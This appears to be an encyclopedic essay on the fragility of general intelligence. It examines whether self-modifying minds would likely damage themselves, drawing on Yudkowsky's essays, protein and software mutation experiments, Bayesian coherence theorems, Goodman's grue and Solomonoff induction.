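# Fragility of general intelligence: how narrow the range of sound minds is, and what follows for self-modification

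## The claim and where it came from

The fragility of general intelligence is the claim that minds which reason well are a tiny fraction of all possible minds, so a mind that rewires or reprograms itself will probably make itself worse. The claim is part of a debate among theorists of artificial intelligence about whether a person or a machine could raise its own intelligence by changing how its mind works, and then use the gain to make further changes. Anyone who expects such self-improvement to succeed has to explain why the changes would not damage the mind before they improved it.

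Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued in "Growing Up is Hard", an essay of 4 January 2009, that the human brain "really is adapted to a very narrow range of operating parameters". He thought people who hope to enhance the brain mistakenly picture intelligence as a dial they can turn up. Natural selection tested each part of the brain only alongside the other parts, working as they usually do. Enlarging one part, or shifting the balance of one chemical messenger, therefore makes the rest run under conditions that selection never tested. He used psychosis to show how small a harmful change can be. A chemical imbalance so slight that researchers still struggle to identify it can leave an ordinary student convinced that everyone around him belongs to a conspiracy. He also thought that getting away with one change did not mean the next would be safe, and that by the fifth or sixth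 the brain might have no slack left.

The essay's forerunner is Yudkowsky's *Algernon's Law*, an online guide to raising human intelligence through neurosurgery, which he began on 18 November 1996 and revised on 26 February 1999. He took the name from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon". The revised version states the law as: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". Otherwise, the reasoning goes, evolution would probably have made the change already. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned much the same idea into a test for proposed medical enhancements. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2009 essay that he would now rather speak of Algernon's "principle", or just cite Bostrom.

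The guide is much more optimistic than the essay. In the 1990s Yudkowsky wanted people to try. The drawback he mostly had in mind was that one ability would gain neurons while another lost them, and he thought a person with a few blind spots might be well worth having. He even expected the brain to contain few tightly interdependent mechanisms, because so much of what makes people clever evolved recently. By 2002 his view had changed. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper he wrote while at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, describes intelligence as a system of subsystems that depend on one another. He wrote that removing the heart does not produce a less efficient human. The 2009 essay keeps that view but describes a greater danger, that a bad change may ruin the whole mind and not just some other ability.

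### What the terms mean

A *mind design* is a full specification of how a mind works, such as a program, the numerical weights of a neural network, or the wiring of a brain. The *design space* is the set of mind designs under discussion, together with a measure of how much any two of them differ. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a piece of software, and he credits Aaron Sloman with describing the space in 1984. Software is a string of bits, and there are 2 to the power of a trillion strings that are a trillion bits long. Almost none of them are minds.

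Humans take up very little of the space of possible minds. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates this by comparing the brains of Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, which have the same layers of cortex, types of neuron and neurotransmitters. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Mind design space is wide* warns that, because the space is so wide, a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one. The sound part of the space could still be narrow, since a tiny fraction of something so large can hold an enormous number of very different good minds. But the warning applies to the fragility claim, because Yudkowsky's evidence in 2009 came from human brains, which form one tight cluster, and extending it to minds in general is a large extrapolation.

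The wiki article *General intelligence* defines the term as the ability to learn to model a wide variety of domains and to plan within and across them. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, lacks this ability. It can find legal moves that lead to a win, but it could never work out that a phone call in the middle of the night would leave its human opponent too tired to play well. The definition requires breadth, so a general mind could still be weaker than a human one and need not be able to solve every problem. General intelligence in this sense distinguishes people from chimpanzees, whereas IQ measures differences between people.

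*Sound reasoning* means forming accurate beliefs and workable plans across many subjects, given the evidence and computing power available. A slow or ill-informed mind can therefore still reason soundly, unlike a broken one. The student who believes in the conspiracy may have kept his memory and fluency, but he draws a wild conclusion from the same evidence his classmates have.

*Self-modification* is a change a mind makes to its own workings, beyond ordinary learning of facts and skills. The mind could be changing any of four things.

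- Its beliefs and habits. A person who studies statistics, or who gives up checking the news at breakfast, changes these. This is ordinary learning, which serves here only as a baseline. Yudkowsky drew the same line in the 1990s when he called his project one of "hardware, not software": he wanted surgery and drugs, and he thought that new ways of thinking could only do so much.
- Its parts or weights. Enlarging the frontal cortex is the example from the 2009 essay. For a neural network, the equivalent is overwriting some of the weights.
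- Its learning procedure, meaning the rule that turns experience into new beliefs and skills. Damage here could stay hidden for a while, since everything the mind already knows is still in place.
- Its goals, meaning what it tries to bring about. A mind can swap these and reason as well as it did before.

Beliefs and weights are hard to separate in a neural network, which stores its facts in its weights and changes them whenever it learns. Self-modification differs from ordinary learning in that the mind chooses the change itself instead of leaving it to the learning procedure. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, sorts improvements into hardware, learning, code and goal system, which is close to the list above. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, use five categories: the rules by which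 an agent updates itself, the range of hypotheses it can represent, its internal layout, the machine it runs on, and the scheduler that selects and approves its changes. They leave out goals because they hold the agent's measure of success fixed. Even so, they prove that edits which raise the agent's score right away can destroy its ability to learn reliably from data, so a mind can ruin its reasoning without changing its goals.

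### The argument in four steps

With these terms, the argument that runs through Yudkowsky's essay and the discussion around it goes like this:

1. Sound designs are rare: only a tiny fraction of the design space reasons soundly.
2. So a change that a mind makes to itself without understanding it will probably turn a sound design into an unsound one.
3. A damaged mind judges its next change worse than an undamaged mind would.
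4. So self-modification usually harms the mind that attempts it, unless the mind understands or checks each change.

This is a reconstruction, and broader than the essay, which never leaves the human brain for long.

People who believe that sound designs are rare usually argue that a design's parts depend on one another. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a toy calculation, though he used it to make a point about genetics. Suppose that an eye needs a retina, a lens, a cornea, an iris and an optic nerve, and that each turns up independently in one individual out of five. Then only one individual in 3,125 has a complete eye. A mind presumably needs far more than five things to go right together.

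A small change to a computer program can do large damage. For example, one routine for finding a name in an alphabetical list compares the name with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats this as long as at least one entry remains. Programmers usually write that last condition as "low <= high", where "low" and "high" are the positions of the first and last remaining entries. Without the equals sign, the routine stops one step too early, with one entry left unchecked. On a list of seven names, it still finds the second, fourth and sixth but reports the other four as missing. It does not crash, and a programmer who tested it only on the fourth name would think it worked.

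Suppose next that the program edits itself, and that before each edit it uses this same routine to look up which of its parts depend on the one it is about to change. It will now overlook some of them and approve edits it should have refused. This illustrates the third step of the argument. Yudkowsky's essay mostly gives another reason to expect later changes to go worse, which is that each one takes the brain further from the conditions in which it evolved. The two reasons are independent, and only the one about judgement involves a mind's errors leading it to make more errors. A successful change has the opposite effect, because it leaves a mind better at choosing the next one. Yudkowsky therefore described unassisted enhancement as a race, in which people try to become clever enough to modify themselves competently before the accumulated damage catches up with them.

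The inference from rarity to probable damage looks weaker. A programmer can make many harmless edits to the look-up routine, such as renaming every variable or rounding the middle position up instead of down, and it will still find all seven names. Working programs are a tiny fraction of all strings of characters, yet many small changes to a working program leave it working. A mind that alters itself makes a small change to a design that already works, rather than drawing a new one at random from all possible designs. Whether the change is dangerous depends on whether similar designs are also sound, and the word "narrow" makes it easy to confuse that question with how rare sound designs are overall.

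### Changes made with understanding

Yudkowsky never claimed that self-modification has to fail. In the 2009 essay, he wrote that one could build a modular, cleanly designed AI that makes a billion upgrades to itself in sequence, each guaranteed to be correct. Such an AI might even upgrade a human brain, by changing one thing while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. His 2002 paper uses the term "seed AI" for a system designed to understand and improve itself, and he expected it to begin with small components and clear measures of performance. He made a similar exemption in his guide from the 1990s, where he wrote that Algernon's Law "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident".

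The claim is therefore about changes that a mind makes without understanding them. That makes it more plausible but much less sweeping, because whether it applies depends on how much a given mind can understand or check. A large neural network, whose weights come from training rather than from a designer, is not the kind of modular machine that Yudkowsky meant to exempt.

One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that the exemption was available to anyone. She argued from the halting theorem that no intelligent system can know how it would react to everything. He answered that such results apply to arbitrary programs, and that a designer can stick to code he understands, just as people can know that 2 + 3 = 5 without a general method for predicting all computations. That seems right as far as it goes. She then replied that a component can do exactly what its proof guarantees and still fail to improve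 the whole mind, once it has to work with all the other components in an unpredictable world. This is a better objection, because a proof of correctness covers only what its author thought to specify.

### Two claims that resemble it

On 29 January 2009, less than four weeks after "Growing Up is Hard", Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile*. The two essays are easy to confuse because in both, losing one part of a complicated thing can ruin the whole, but the second is about what a mind wants. Yudkowsky argued that if you leave the dislike of repetition out of an otherwise complete copy of human values, you may get a future in which one highly optimized experience repeats forever. The mind that brings this about reasons correctly. The two kinds of fragility have opposite effects on how dangerous an AI is. An AI with the wrong goals is more dangerous the better it reasons, and if its reasoning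 broke at the slightest disturbance, it would have a harder time getting what it wants.

The other claim is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to sound reasoning as defined above. To show that someone with this skill can have absurd preferences, he borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hedonist who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may still plan flawlessly. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it has no bearing on how rare good reasoners are or how easily they break.

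Bostrom adds a caveat about minds that can modify themselves, which is the one place where the two subjects overlap. He remarks that if a clever mind badly wanted to be stupid, it might soon make itself so. Such a mind would be destroying its reasoning on purpose, whereas the minds in the four-step argument are trying to get smarter.

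## What it means for the set of sound minds to be narrow

When people call the set of sound minds "narrow", they may have any of four properties in mind:

- *Rarity* is how small a fraction of the design space reasons soundly.
- *Tolerance* is the share of small changes to a sound design that leave it sound.
- *Connectedness* is whether a series of small steps, each ending in a sound design, leads from one sound design to another.
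- *Self-correction* is the tendency of a slightly faulty reasoner to find and repair its own faults.

Rarity describes the whole design space, while tolerance concerns only the designs close to a particular one. Evolutionary biologists make the same distinction. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of how genes map onto traits, defines the "genotypic robustness" of a gene sequence as the number of single mutations that leave its trait unchanged. It uses "navigability" for the ability to move through the space of sequences by harmless mutations, which is close to connectedness. Self-correction differs from the other three properties because it concerns what a mind does after a change has damaged it, so brittle and tolerant minds alike could have it or lack it.

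### A mind of 1,000 bits

Suppose that a mind design is a string of 1,000 bits. For the mind to be sound, a hundred of them must each have the right value, and the other 900 make no difference. A random string gets all hundred right with probability 2^-100, or about 1 in 10^30. Sound designs are therefore extremely rare, yet 90% of single-bit changes to a sound design do no harm, because they fall on bits that make no difference.

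Each blind change leaves the design sound with probability 0.9, so about 35% of copies are still sound after 10 independent changes, and only about 0.5% after 50. A later change could undo an earlier one, but too rarely to matter here. A tolerance of 90% therefore protects a mind well if it makes one or two blind changes, but hardly at all if it makes dozens.

If the design has only 100 bits and all of them must be right, sound designs are exactly as rare as before, but now any change to a sound design ruins it. If the design has five bits and all five must be right, one design in 32 is sound, and any change still ruins it. Sound designs can also be both common and brittle when the designs are long. Suppose a 1,000-bit string is sound whenever it contains an even number of ones. Half of all strings are then sound, yet flipping any single bit of a sound string breaks it. Engineers use this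 rule to detect errors in transmitted data because it catches any single-bit error.

Connectedness also varies independently of tolerance. Suppose that the hundred critical bits can match either a certain pattern or its exact opposite. Tolerance is still 90%, but a mind changing from one pattern to the other one bit at a time would pass through 99 broken designs. A design with 990 critical bits has a tolerance of only 1%, but all its sound versions are connected because they differ only in the ten free bits.

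| Rule for a sound 1,000-bit design | Fraction of designs that are sound | Single-bit changes that do no harm | Do one-bit steps connect all sound designs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits must match a pattern | 1 in 10^30 | 90% | Yes |
| 990 bits must match a pattern | 1 in 10^298 | 1% | Yes |
| 100 bits must match a pattern or its opposite | 1 in 6 × 10^29 | 90% | No |
| The number of ones must be even | 1 in 2 | 0% | No |

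None of the three properties in the table implies another, but extreme rarity does limit tolerance. If 2^k of the n-bit strings are sound, then on average at most k/n of the single-bit changes to a sound string are harmless. The model with 100 critical bits reaches this limit exactly. The limit hardly matters for long designs. If a mind were a trillion bits long and a billion of them had to be exactly right, only about 1 in 10^(300 million) strings would be sound, yet 99.9% of single-bit changes to that mind could be harmless. Rarity forces a design to be brittle only when sound strings are so rare that nearly every bit has to matter.

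### How rare and how tolerant proteins are

The toy model shows that being both rare and tolerant is possible, and proteins are a real example. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids, and it usually has to fold into a particular shape to do its job. There are about 10^104 possible chains of 80 amino acids, far too many to try.

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made 6 × 10^12 proteins, each a chain of 80 random amino acids. They attached each protein to the messenger RNA that encoded it, so that they could copy it later. They selected the proteins that bound to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, then copied them and repeated the selection. This produced four families of ATP-binding proteins, which seemed to be unrelated to one another or to any known protein. In *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*,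 a report on the experiment, Brem (2001) gives their estimate that about one random chain in 10^11 has a given biological activity. She adds that proteins from the early rounds seem to have used the attached RNA to help them bind, so chains that work unaided may be rarer still. Binding one molecule is also among the easier things a protein can do.

In *Protein tolerance to random amino acid change*, Guo, Choe and Loeb (2004) measured how often a random change breaks a working protein. They made three collections of about 100,000 mutants each of a human enzyme that repairs DNA, with an average of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.2 amino acid changes per mutant. From the share of mutants in each collection that still worked, they calculated that a single random replacement inactivates the enzyme 34% of the time, give or take 6 percentage points. They found similar rates when they reanalysed data on a variety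 of other proteins. About two thirds of single changes therefore leave the enzyme working, but at that rate fewer than 2% of copies would still work after ten changes.

The two experiments used different proteins, so they do not measure the rarity and tolerance of the same design. Keefe and Szostak's results give a hint about both. After they added random mutations and selected again, the eight proteins they purified were only about 80% identical to one another, according to Brem. Proteins that differed at about 16 of their 80 positions could all bind ATP, although selection had picked them out and nobody counted the mutants that failed.

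Two thirds may be too high, because an experimenter's test can miss damage. Rockah-Shmuel, Tóth-Petróczy and Tawfik (2015), in *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift*, put a bacterial enzyme through 17 rounds of mutation and selection. This enzyme marks DNA at certain sites, and a partner enzyme cuts DNA that lacks the marks. A mutated gene therefore survived only if the enzyme it encoded had worked well enough to protect it. About 67% of the mutations that changed an amino acid were harmful, and another 16% probably were. The harmful mutations include some that only made the enzyme work less well, because selection removed those too over many rounds. The paper also mentions Hsp90, a protein that seemed to tolerate changes at positions that hardly vary in nature. The same changes did harm when cells made less of the protein, because a surplus had been hiding the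 damage.

A narrow test, like a lenient one, can pass things that are not sound. In *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains*, Beltran, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each of 563,534 protein variants was present in the cell, which shows whether a variant is stable but not whether it works. The variants came from 522 domains, the parts of a protein that fold independently. The researchers then compared their results with a language model's estimates of how well each variant would fare in evolution. For 24% of the mutations they analysed, the estimated harm was greater than the loss of stability could explain.

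Even if the pessimistic figures are right and only a sixth of changes are harmless, that is far more than the one in 10^11 that rarity alone would suggest. But proteins also show why a few harmless changes are poor evidence that the next will be harmless. *Thermodynamic Prediction of Protein Neutrality* (Bloom, Silberg and colleagues, 2004) explains this by spare stability. Most substitutions make a protein a little less stable, and it fails when its stability drops below a threshold. A protein with stability to spare tolerates the first few substitutions well. Once that surplus is gone, each further substitution breaks about the same fraction of the remaining copies, as in the 1,000-bit model. Yudkowsky worried that repeated enhancements would use up a brain's slack in much the same way.

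### Neutral networks

Working designs can be rare and still tolerate small changes if they lie close together. In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith made this point about proteins. He imagined all possible proteins as a space in which neighbours differ by one mutation, and argued that evolution could proceed if each working protein had at least one working neighbour. If a protein has N neighbours, the fraction that work must exceed 1/N. He thought this was likely, because a neighbour of a working protein is almost certainly more likely to work than a random sequence.

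Peter Schuster and colleagues later coined the term *neutral network* for a set of sequences that all give the same result and are connected by single mutations. Andreas Wagner, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Zurich, made such networks central to his explanation of how organisms can both withstand mutations and evolve new traits. The standard example is RNA, a chain of four kinds of nucleotide that folds back on itself. According to *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, there are 4^L RNA sequences of length L but only about 1.8^L shapes. At a length of 100, an average shape takes up about 1 in 3 × 10^25 of all sequences, yet some 5 × 10^34 sequences fold into it. A population can move through such a network one mutation at a time without losing the shape, and different new shapes are one mutation away at different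 points in the network. Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, note that in the few molecular cases biologists have studied, shapes with more sequences are also more robust to mutation, so rarity and fragility are linked to some extent.

*Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness* (Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues, 2015) tests how much the clustering matters. It compares computer models of RNA folding, protein folding and the assembly of several proteins into a larger structure with random counterparts. In each counterpart, every shape has the same number of sequences as in the original model, and so is equally rare, but the sequences are scattered at random. Tolerance of mutations could be many orders of magnitude higher in the original models.

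In the random counterpart, sound designs are scattered at random, so a neighbour of a sound mind is no more likely to be sound than any other design. With a rarity of 1 in 10^30, a single blind change would almost certainly ruin a sound mind. But sound designs can be rare without being scattered at random. Step 2 of the argument from fragility, that a blind change will probably ruin a sound mind, therefore does not follow from step 1 alone. It also needs the premise that sound minds have low tolerance, which requires separate evidence.

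Even a system that tolerates many small changes may have working versions that it cannot reach through small changes without breaking along the way. In RNA, certain pairs of nucleotides bond to hold the shape together, and C bonds with G. Turning a C–G pair into a G–C pair takes two mutations, and the first breaks the bond. As Greenbury and colleagues explain, a stem with n such bonds divides the sequences for that shape into about 2^n separate networks, often of similar size. *Regulatory networks and connected components of the neutral space* (2009) reports that the set of equivalent gene networks is also disconnected in a model of genes that switch one another on and off. If minds are like this, a mind that takes only small, safe steps could stay sound indefinitely and still never reach some much better design, because every series of small steps to it passes through unsound designs.

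### What happens to programs after random edits

Software is closer to a mind than a protein is, and programmers generally think of it as brittle. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested this on 22 programs totaling more than 150,000 lines of code. They made one random edit at a time, either deleting a piece of code, copying it to another place, or swapping it with another piece. They edited both the source code that programmers write and the assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from it. Then they ran each program's test suite, a set of inputs with known correct results. They edited only code that the tests ran, since changes elsewhere would have passed automatically. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed every test.

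That figure depends heavily on the tests. For the image-processing library tiff, which had ten tests, 90.4% of edits to the assembly code passed. For the audio encoder oggenc, 22.1% passed one test suite and 72.3% passed another, although the second suite also changed which code was eligible for editing. The paper argues that weak tests cannot explain the whole effect, which seems right. Four small sorting programs with tests that covered every instruction still tolerated 26.7% of edits, and four benchmark programs, most with thousands of tests each, tolerated 29.8%, compared with an average of 43.7% for the everyday programs. A quarter to a third is probably a better estimate of real tolerance than the overall average.

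The researchers also inspected 35 edited versions of bubble sort, a sorting program, that had passed all their tests. All 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal variables with no effect, and one did unnecessary work because it had lost an optimisation. But when the researchers tested only whether bubble sort compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of the edited versions passed, compared with about a quarter under the proper tests. So more than half of the edits produced a program that ran without crashing but did not do its job. A mind that took still running as evidence of still being sound would make this mistake most of the time.

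Ordinary test suites also miss some changes in a program's behavior. In a further experiment, the researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and held back the tests that would have exposed them. They then generated 5,000 edited versions of each program that passed the remaining tests. In eight of the programs, at least one version accidentally fixed a planted bug. The remaining tests did not detect these fixes, and they would also have missed an edit that introduced a new bug of the same kind.

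A program can change much further without breaking if it is tested after every edit. Schulte and colleagues started from a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines of assembly code, made one edit after another, and discarded every version that failed. This produced 100 working versions, each 250 edits away from the original. Only about 26% of single edits to the original were harmless, so at that rate the chance of surviving 250 edits without the tests would have been about 1 in 10^146. The versions also became more tolerant of edits, because a program is more likely to leave working descendants if more of the programs one edit away from it work. This is also a reason for caution about the protein results. Evolution works by small steps too, and may have brought natural proteins to unusually tolerant parts of the space of possible proteins. A mind built in another way might be less tolerant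 of changes.

### Chosen changes and the choice of notation

A mind that modifies itself chooses its changes instead of flipping bits at random. If it can test each change and undo it, it needs only one sound neighbouring design and a way to recognise it, which is close to Maynard Smith's condition for evolution. A mind that changes itself blindly and cannot undo the result is safe only if nearly all the neighbouring designs are sound.

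Choosing changes instead of making them at random can also make things worse. In the 1,000-bit model the harmless changes are useless, because the 900 free bits do nothing. A mind that wants to reason better has to edit the parts that do the reasoning, where mistakes do serious harm. Guo and colleagues found that the DNA repair enzyme tolerated the most substitutions in surface loops away from the DNA, and few at positions that evolution had conserved. An average over random positions therefore understates the risk of editing the parts that matter. A mind that picks the best-looking of many possible changes will also tend to find ones that score well on its test without being better. For example, if it wanted a faster sorting program and checked only for crashes, it would end up with one that returned the list unsorted.

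The share of harmless changes also depends on what counts as one small change, which depends on how the design is written down. Schulte and colleagues concede that a competent programmer could get almost any tolerance they liked by inventing suitable kinds of edit. When they compared the same sorting methods across programming languages, quicksort compiled from C++ tolerated 42% of edits to its assembly code, but quicksort compiled from OCaml tolerated only 11%. Douglas Lenat's program AM, which invented mathematical concepts by mutating short pieces of LISP code, owed some of its success to how well LISP suited mathematics. The weights of a trained neural network are another notation, and they have their own tolerance for small changes.

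In the 1,000-bit example, changing how minds are encoded can change how fragile they are without changing how rare sound ones are. Encrypting every string with a cipher that scrambles all 1,000 bits together, and decrypting it whenever the mind runs, leaves the minds the same and exactly 1 in 10^30 strings sound, but flipping one bit of an encrypted string now turns the whole design into gibberish. Storing each bit three times and using the majority value also leaves the rarity unchanged, but a sound mind whose copies of each bit all agree survives any single flip, and its chance of surviving 50 random flips is about 92%, compared with 0.5% in the original encoding. If the mind also corrects itself by resetting any outvoted bit after each flip, the damage never builds up.

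A brain can also be described in more than one natural notation. In a wiring diagram, losing one neuron is a tiny change and enlarging the frontal cortex is a huge one, but altering a few genes might be enough to enlarge it. The chemical imbalance in Yudkowsky's example of psychosis is small when measured as a concentration, but it affects a great many connections at once. A brain could easily tolerate the loss of single neurons and still be very sensitive to small genetic or chemical changes.

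## How far the rules of good reasoning fix the design of a mind

Sound reasoning is harder to define than ATP binding in a protein or sorting in a program, which a simple test can detect. The definition affects how many designs for a mind qualify as sound. If there is only one correct way to draw conclusions from evidence, all sound minds must share it, and any change that takes a mind away from it does some harm. A mind has more room to change if there are many correct ways.

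### The case for a single correct method

People who think there is only one right way to reason usually have probability theory in mind. They describe a belief as a *credence*, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and call a set of credences *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the credences in a claim and in its negation must add up to 1. When evidence arrives, a coherent reasoner lowers its credence in every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the remaining credences in proportion until they add up to 1 again. People who hold that good reasoning works like this are called Bayesians, and they can cite several theorems in support.

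The Dutch book argument assumes that someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim should be willing to pay up to $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person whose credence is 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She buys a $100 bet on each, for $75 and $30, spending $105 in total. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she loses $5 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is a *Dutch book*. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one. According to the same encyclopedia's *Dutch Book Arguments*, two mathematicians independently proved the converse in 1955, that if a person's credences follow the rules, no finite set of bets at her own odds guarantees her a loss.

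The person in the example could refuse to bet. A generous bookmaker could also reverse the bets to guarantee her a gain, an arrangement the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". The theorem therefore shows that her credences imply two incompatible values for the same thing, not that she will lose money.

Richard Cox, an American physicist, reached the same rules in 1946 without mentioning bets. He assumed that a reasoner measures the plausibility of a claim with a single number. The plausibility of "not A" must depend only on the plausibility of A, and the plausibility of "A and B" only on the plausibilities of B and of A given B. Cox also required different ways of calculating a plausibility to agree, so that, for instance, building up "A and B and C" from either end gives the same number. With some assumptions about smoothness, this leaves multiplication as the only way to combine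 plausibilities, apart from changes of scale like the one between odds and percentages.

Cox's proof has a gap. It needs the consistency requirement to hold for every triple of numbers, but a finite set of claims supplies only finitely many triples. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern used this gap to build a finite example that meets Cox's assumptions but matches no assignment of probabilities. The usual repair, as Halpern explains in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, works only in infinite domains, whereas many problems in AI are finite. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) found no proof that covered both a roll of two dice and the spaces of functions that some statisticians use. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) then proved a result similar to Cox's for finite problems, using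 different assumptions and without requiring that every pair of plausibilities be comparable. Cox's conclusion therefore looks fairly safe for finite problems.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied how someone should act after seeing some data, without knowing which of several possible worlds produced them. His complete class theorem assumes that she can list the worlds and the loss each action would bring in each. Suppose that no other rule for choosing actions does at least as well as hers in every world and better in at least one. Then, under some technical conditions, her rule is one that a Bayesian would follow given some *prior*, meaning the credences a reasoner has before seeing the evidence.

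This is less restrictive than it sounds. For example, suppose someone has to guess after a single toss whether a coin lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

| Rule | Wrong guesses if the coin favors heads | Wrong guesses if it favors tails |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the side that came up | 10% | 10% |
| Guess the side that did not come up | 90% | 90% |
| Always guess heads | 0% | 100% |

Guessing the side that did not come up fails Wald's test, because guessing the side that did is better whichever side the coin favors. Always guessing heads passes, because no rule can beat it if the coin favors heads. A Bayesian who started out 95% sure that the coin favors heads would also always guess heads, since one toss of tails would still leave her 68% sure.

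Thane Ruthenis draws a much stronger conclusion in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay arguing that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Citing the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who built on Cox, Ruthenis describes probability theory as the correct system of inference, which anything that reasons correctly would implement. Ruthenis uses probability theory as an example of how reality can permit only one way to do something, and adds that any departure from the requirements produces "a very malfunctioning system".

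The Dutch book theorem does not support that last claim. With credences of 0.701 and 0.300, the person in the example would lose ten cents instead of five dollars. The guaranteed loss is proportional to the error, so a slightly incoherent mind is only slightly faulty, at least by this measure. The theorems also constrain how a mind's credences fit together, not the mechanism that produces them.

Ruthenis's other example, Turing-completeness, shows how much that leaves open. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Laptops qualify apart from their limited memory, and so does Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to their own state and that of their two neighbors. The two have hardly any structure in common. A reader of the essay objected that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low, and that reaching it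 does not make useful programs easy to find. Ruthenis replied that general intelligence also needs a way of planning with whatever new concepts a mind constructs. But the essay describes both Turing-completeness and the rules of probability as low bars. If they are, they give us little reason to think that few minds could meet them.

### What coherence leaves open

Coherence does not determine the prior. Suppose someone has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rules of probability do not determine whether she should now be more confident that the next raven will be black. Her confidence goes up under some coherent priors and down under others.

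The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised the best-known example in the 1950s. An object is *grue* if it is first examined before a certain date, say the start of 2030, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Ada starts with a credence of 80% that all emeralds are green and 1% that all are grue, and Ben starts with the reverse. Both put the remaining 19% on possibilities that the emeralds seen so far rule out. After looking at the same emeralds and updating in the same way, Ada is 98.8% sure that all emeralds are green, and Ben is 98.8% sure that all are grue. Ada therefore expects an emerald first examined in 2030 to be green, while Ben expects it to be blue.

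Observing more emeralds before 2030 will not bring Ada and Ben closer to agreement, because both hypotheses predict each observation equally well. A green emerald in 2030 would refute Ben's hypothesis, and he would then agree with Ada. But if his prior had favored a series of similar hypotheses, with the color changing in 2031, 2032 and so on, he could make the same mistake every year.

Goodman answered the objection that Ben's hypothesis is needlessly complicated by showing that simplicity depends on the language. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise", and would think that Ada's hypothesis was the one with an arbitrary date in it. The tolerance of a design depends on the notation in much the same way.

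Ben is coherent, but if emeralds stay green he does not reason soundly, because he ends up with false beliefs that his evidence did not require. The rules of probability permit a vast range of minds, but most of them could be like Ben, so the size of that range does not show that sound minds are common.

The no-free-lunch theorems establish this point for learning in general. David Wolpert, an American physicist and computer scientist, proved in 1996 that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases, on average across all possible worlds weighted equally. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a similar result for methods of searching for the best solution to a problem.

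For example, someone might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and have to predict the third. Each of the four possible beginnings can continue in two ways (11 becomes either 110 or 111), and any rule she uses predicts only one of them. So every rule is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences, including the rule that the third digit repeats the second and the rule that it differs.

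If the sequences 000 and 111 are instead three times as likely as each of the others, expecting the last digit to repeat succeeds two thirds of the time, and expecting a change succeeds only one third. The tie depended on weighting all eight equally, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Nearly all long sequences are patternless, in that fewer than one in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. The theorems therefore have little bearing on a world with regularities, where some methods of learning do far better than others. They do show that no mind is sound regardless of its surroundings. A mind's prior has to suit the world it is in, and logic alone cannot determine which prior does.

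### Ideal reasoners with bad priors

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to suit any world with regularities. *Solomonoff induction* treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit program gets about a thousandth of the weight of a 10-bit one. To predict the next digit of a sequence, the method takes every program whose output matches the digits so far and adds up the weights of those that predict each possible next digit. Nothing can carry this out, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce the required output.

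In theory, the method learns very well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restates the main result. If a deterministic program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions has a limit that depends on the length of the shortest such program and stays the same however long the sequence is.

Program lengths depend on the programming language, or strictly on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. Ben could use a machine that describes grue things briefly. But any universal machine can imitate any other with a translating program of fixed length, so a different choice raises the limit on errors by only a fixed number. Predictors with very different priors can therefore all learn the same sequence in the end. This supports the view that sound minds are plentiful, although the fixed number can exceed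 the number of predictions a mind makes in its lifetime.

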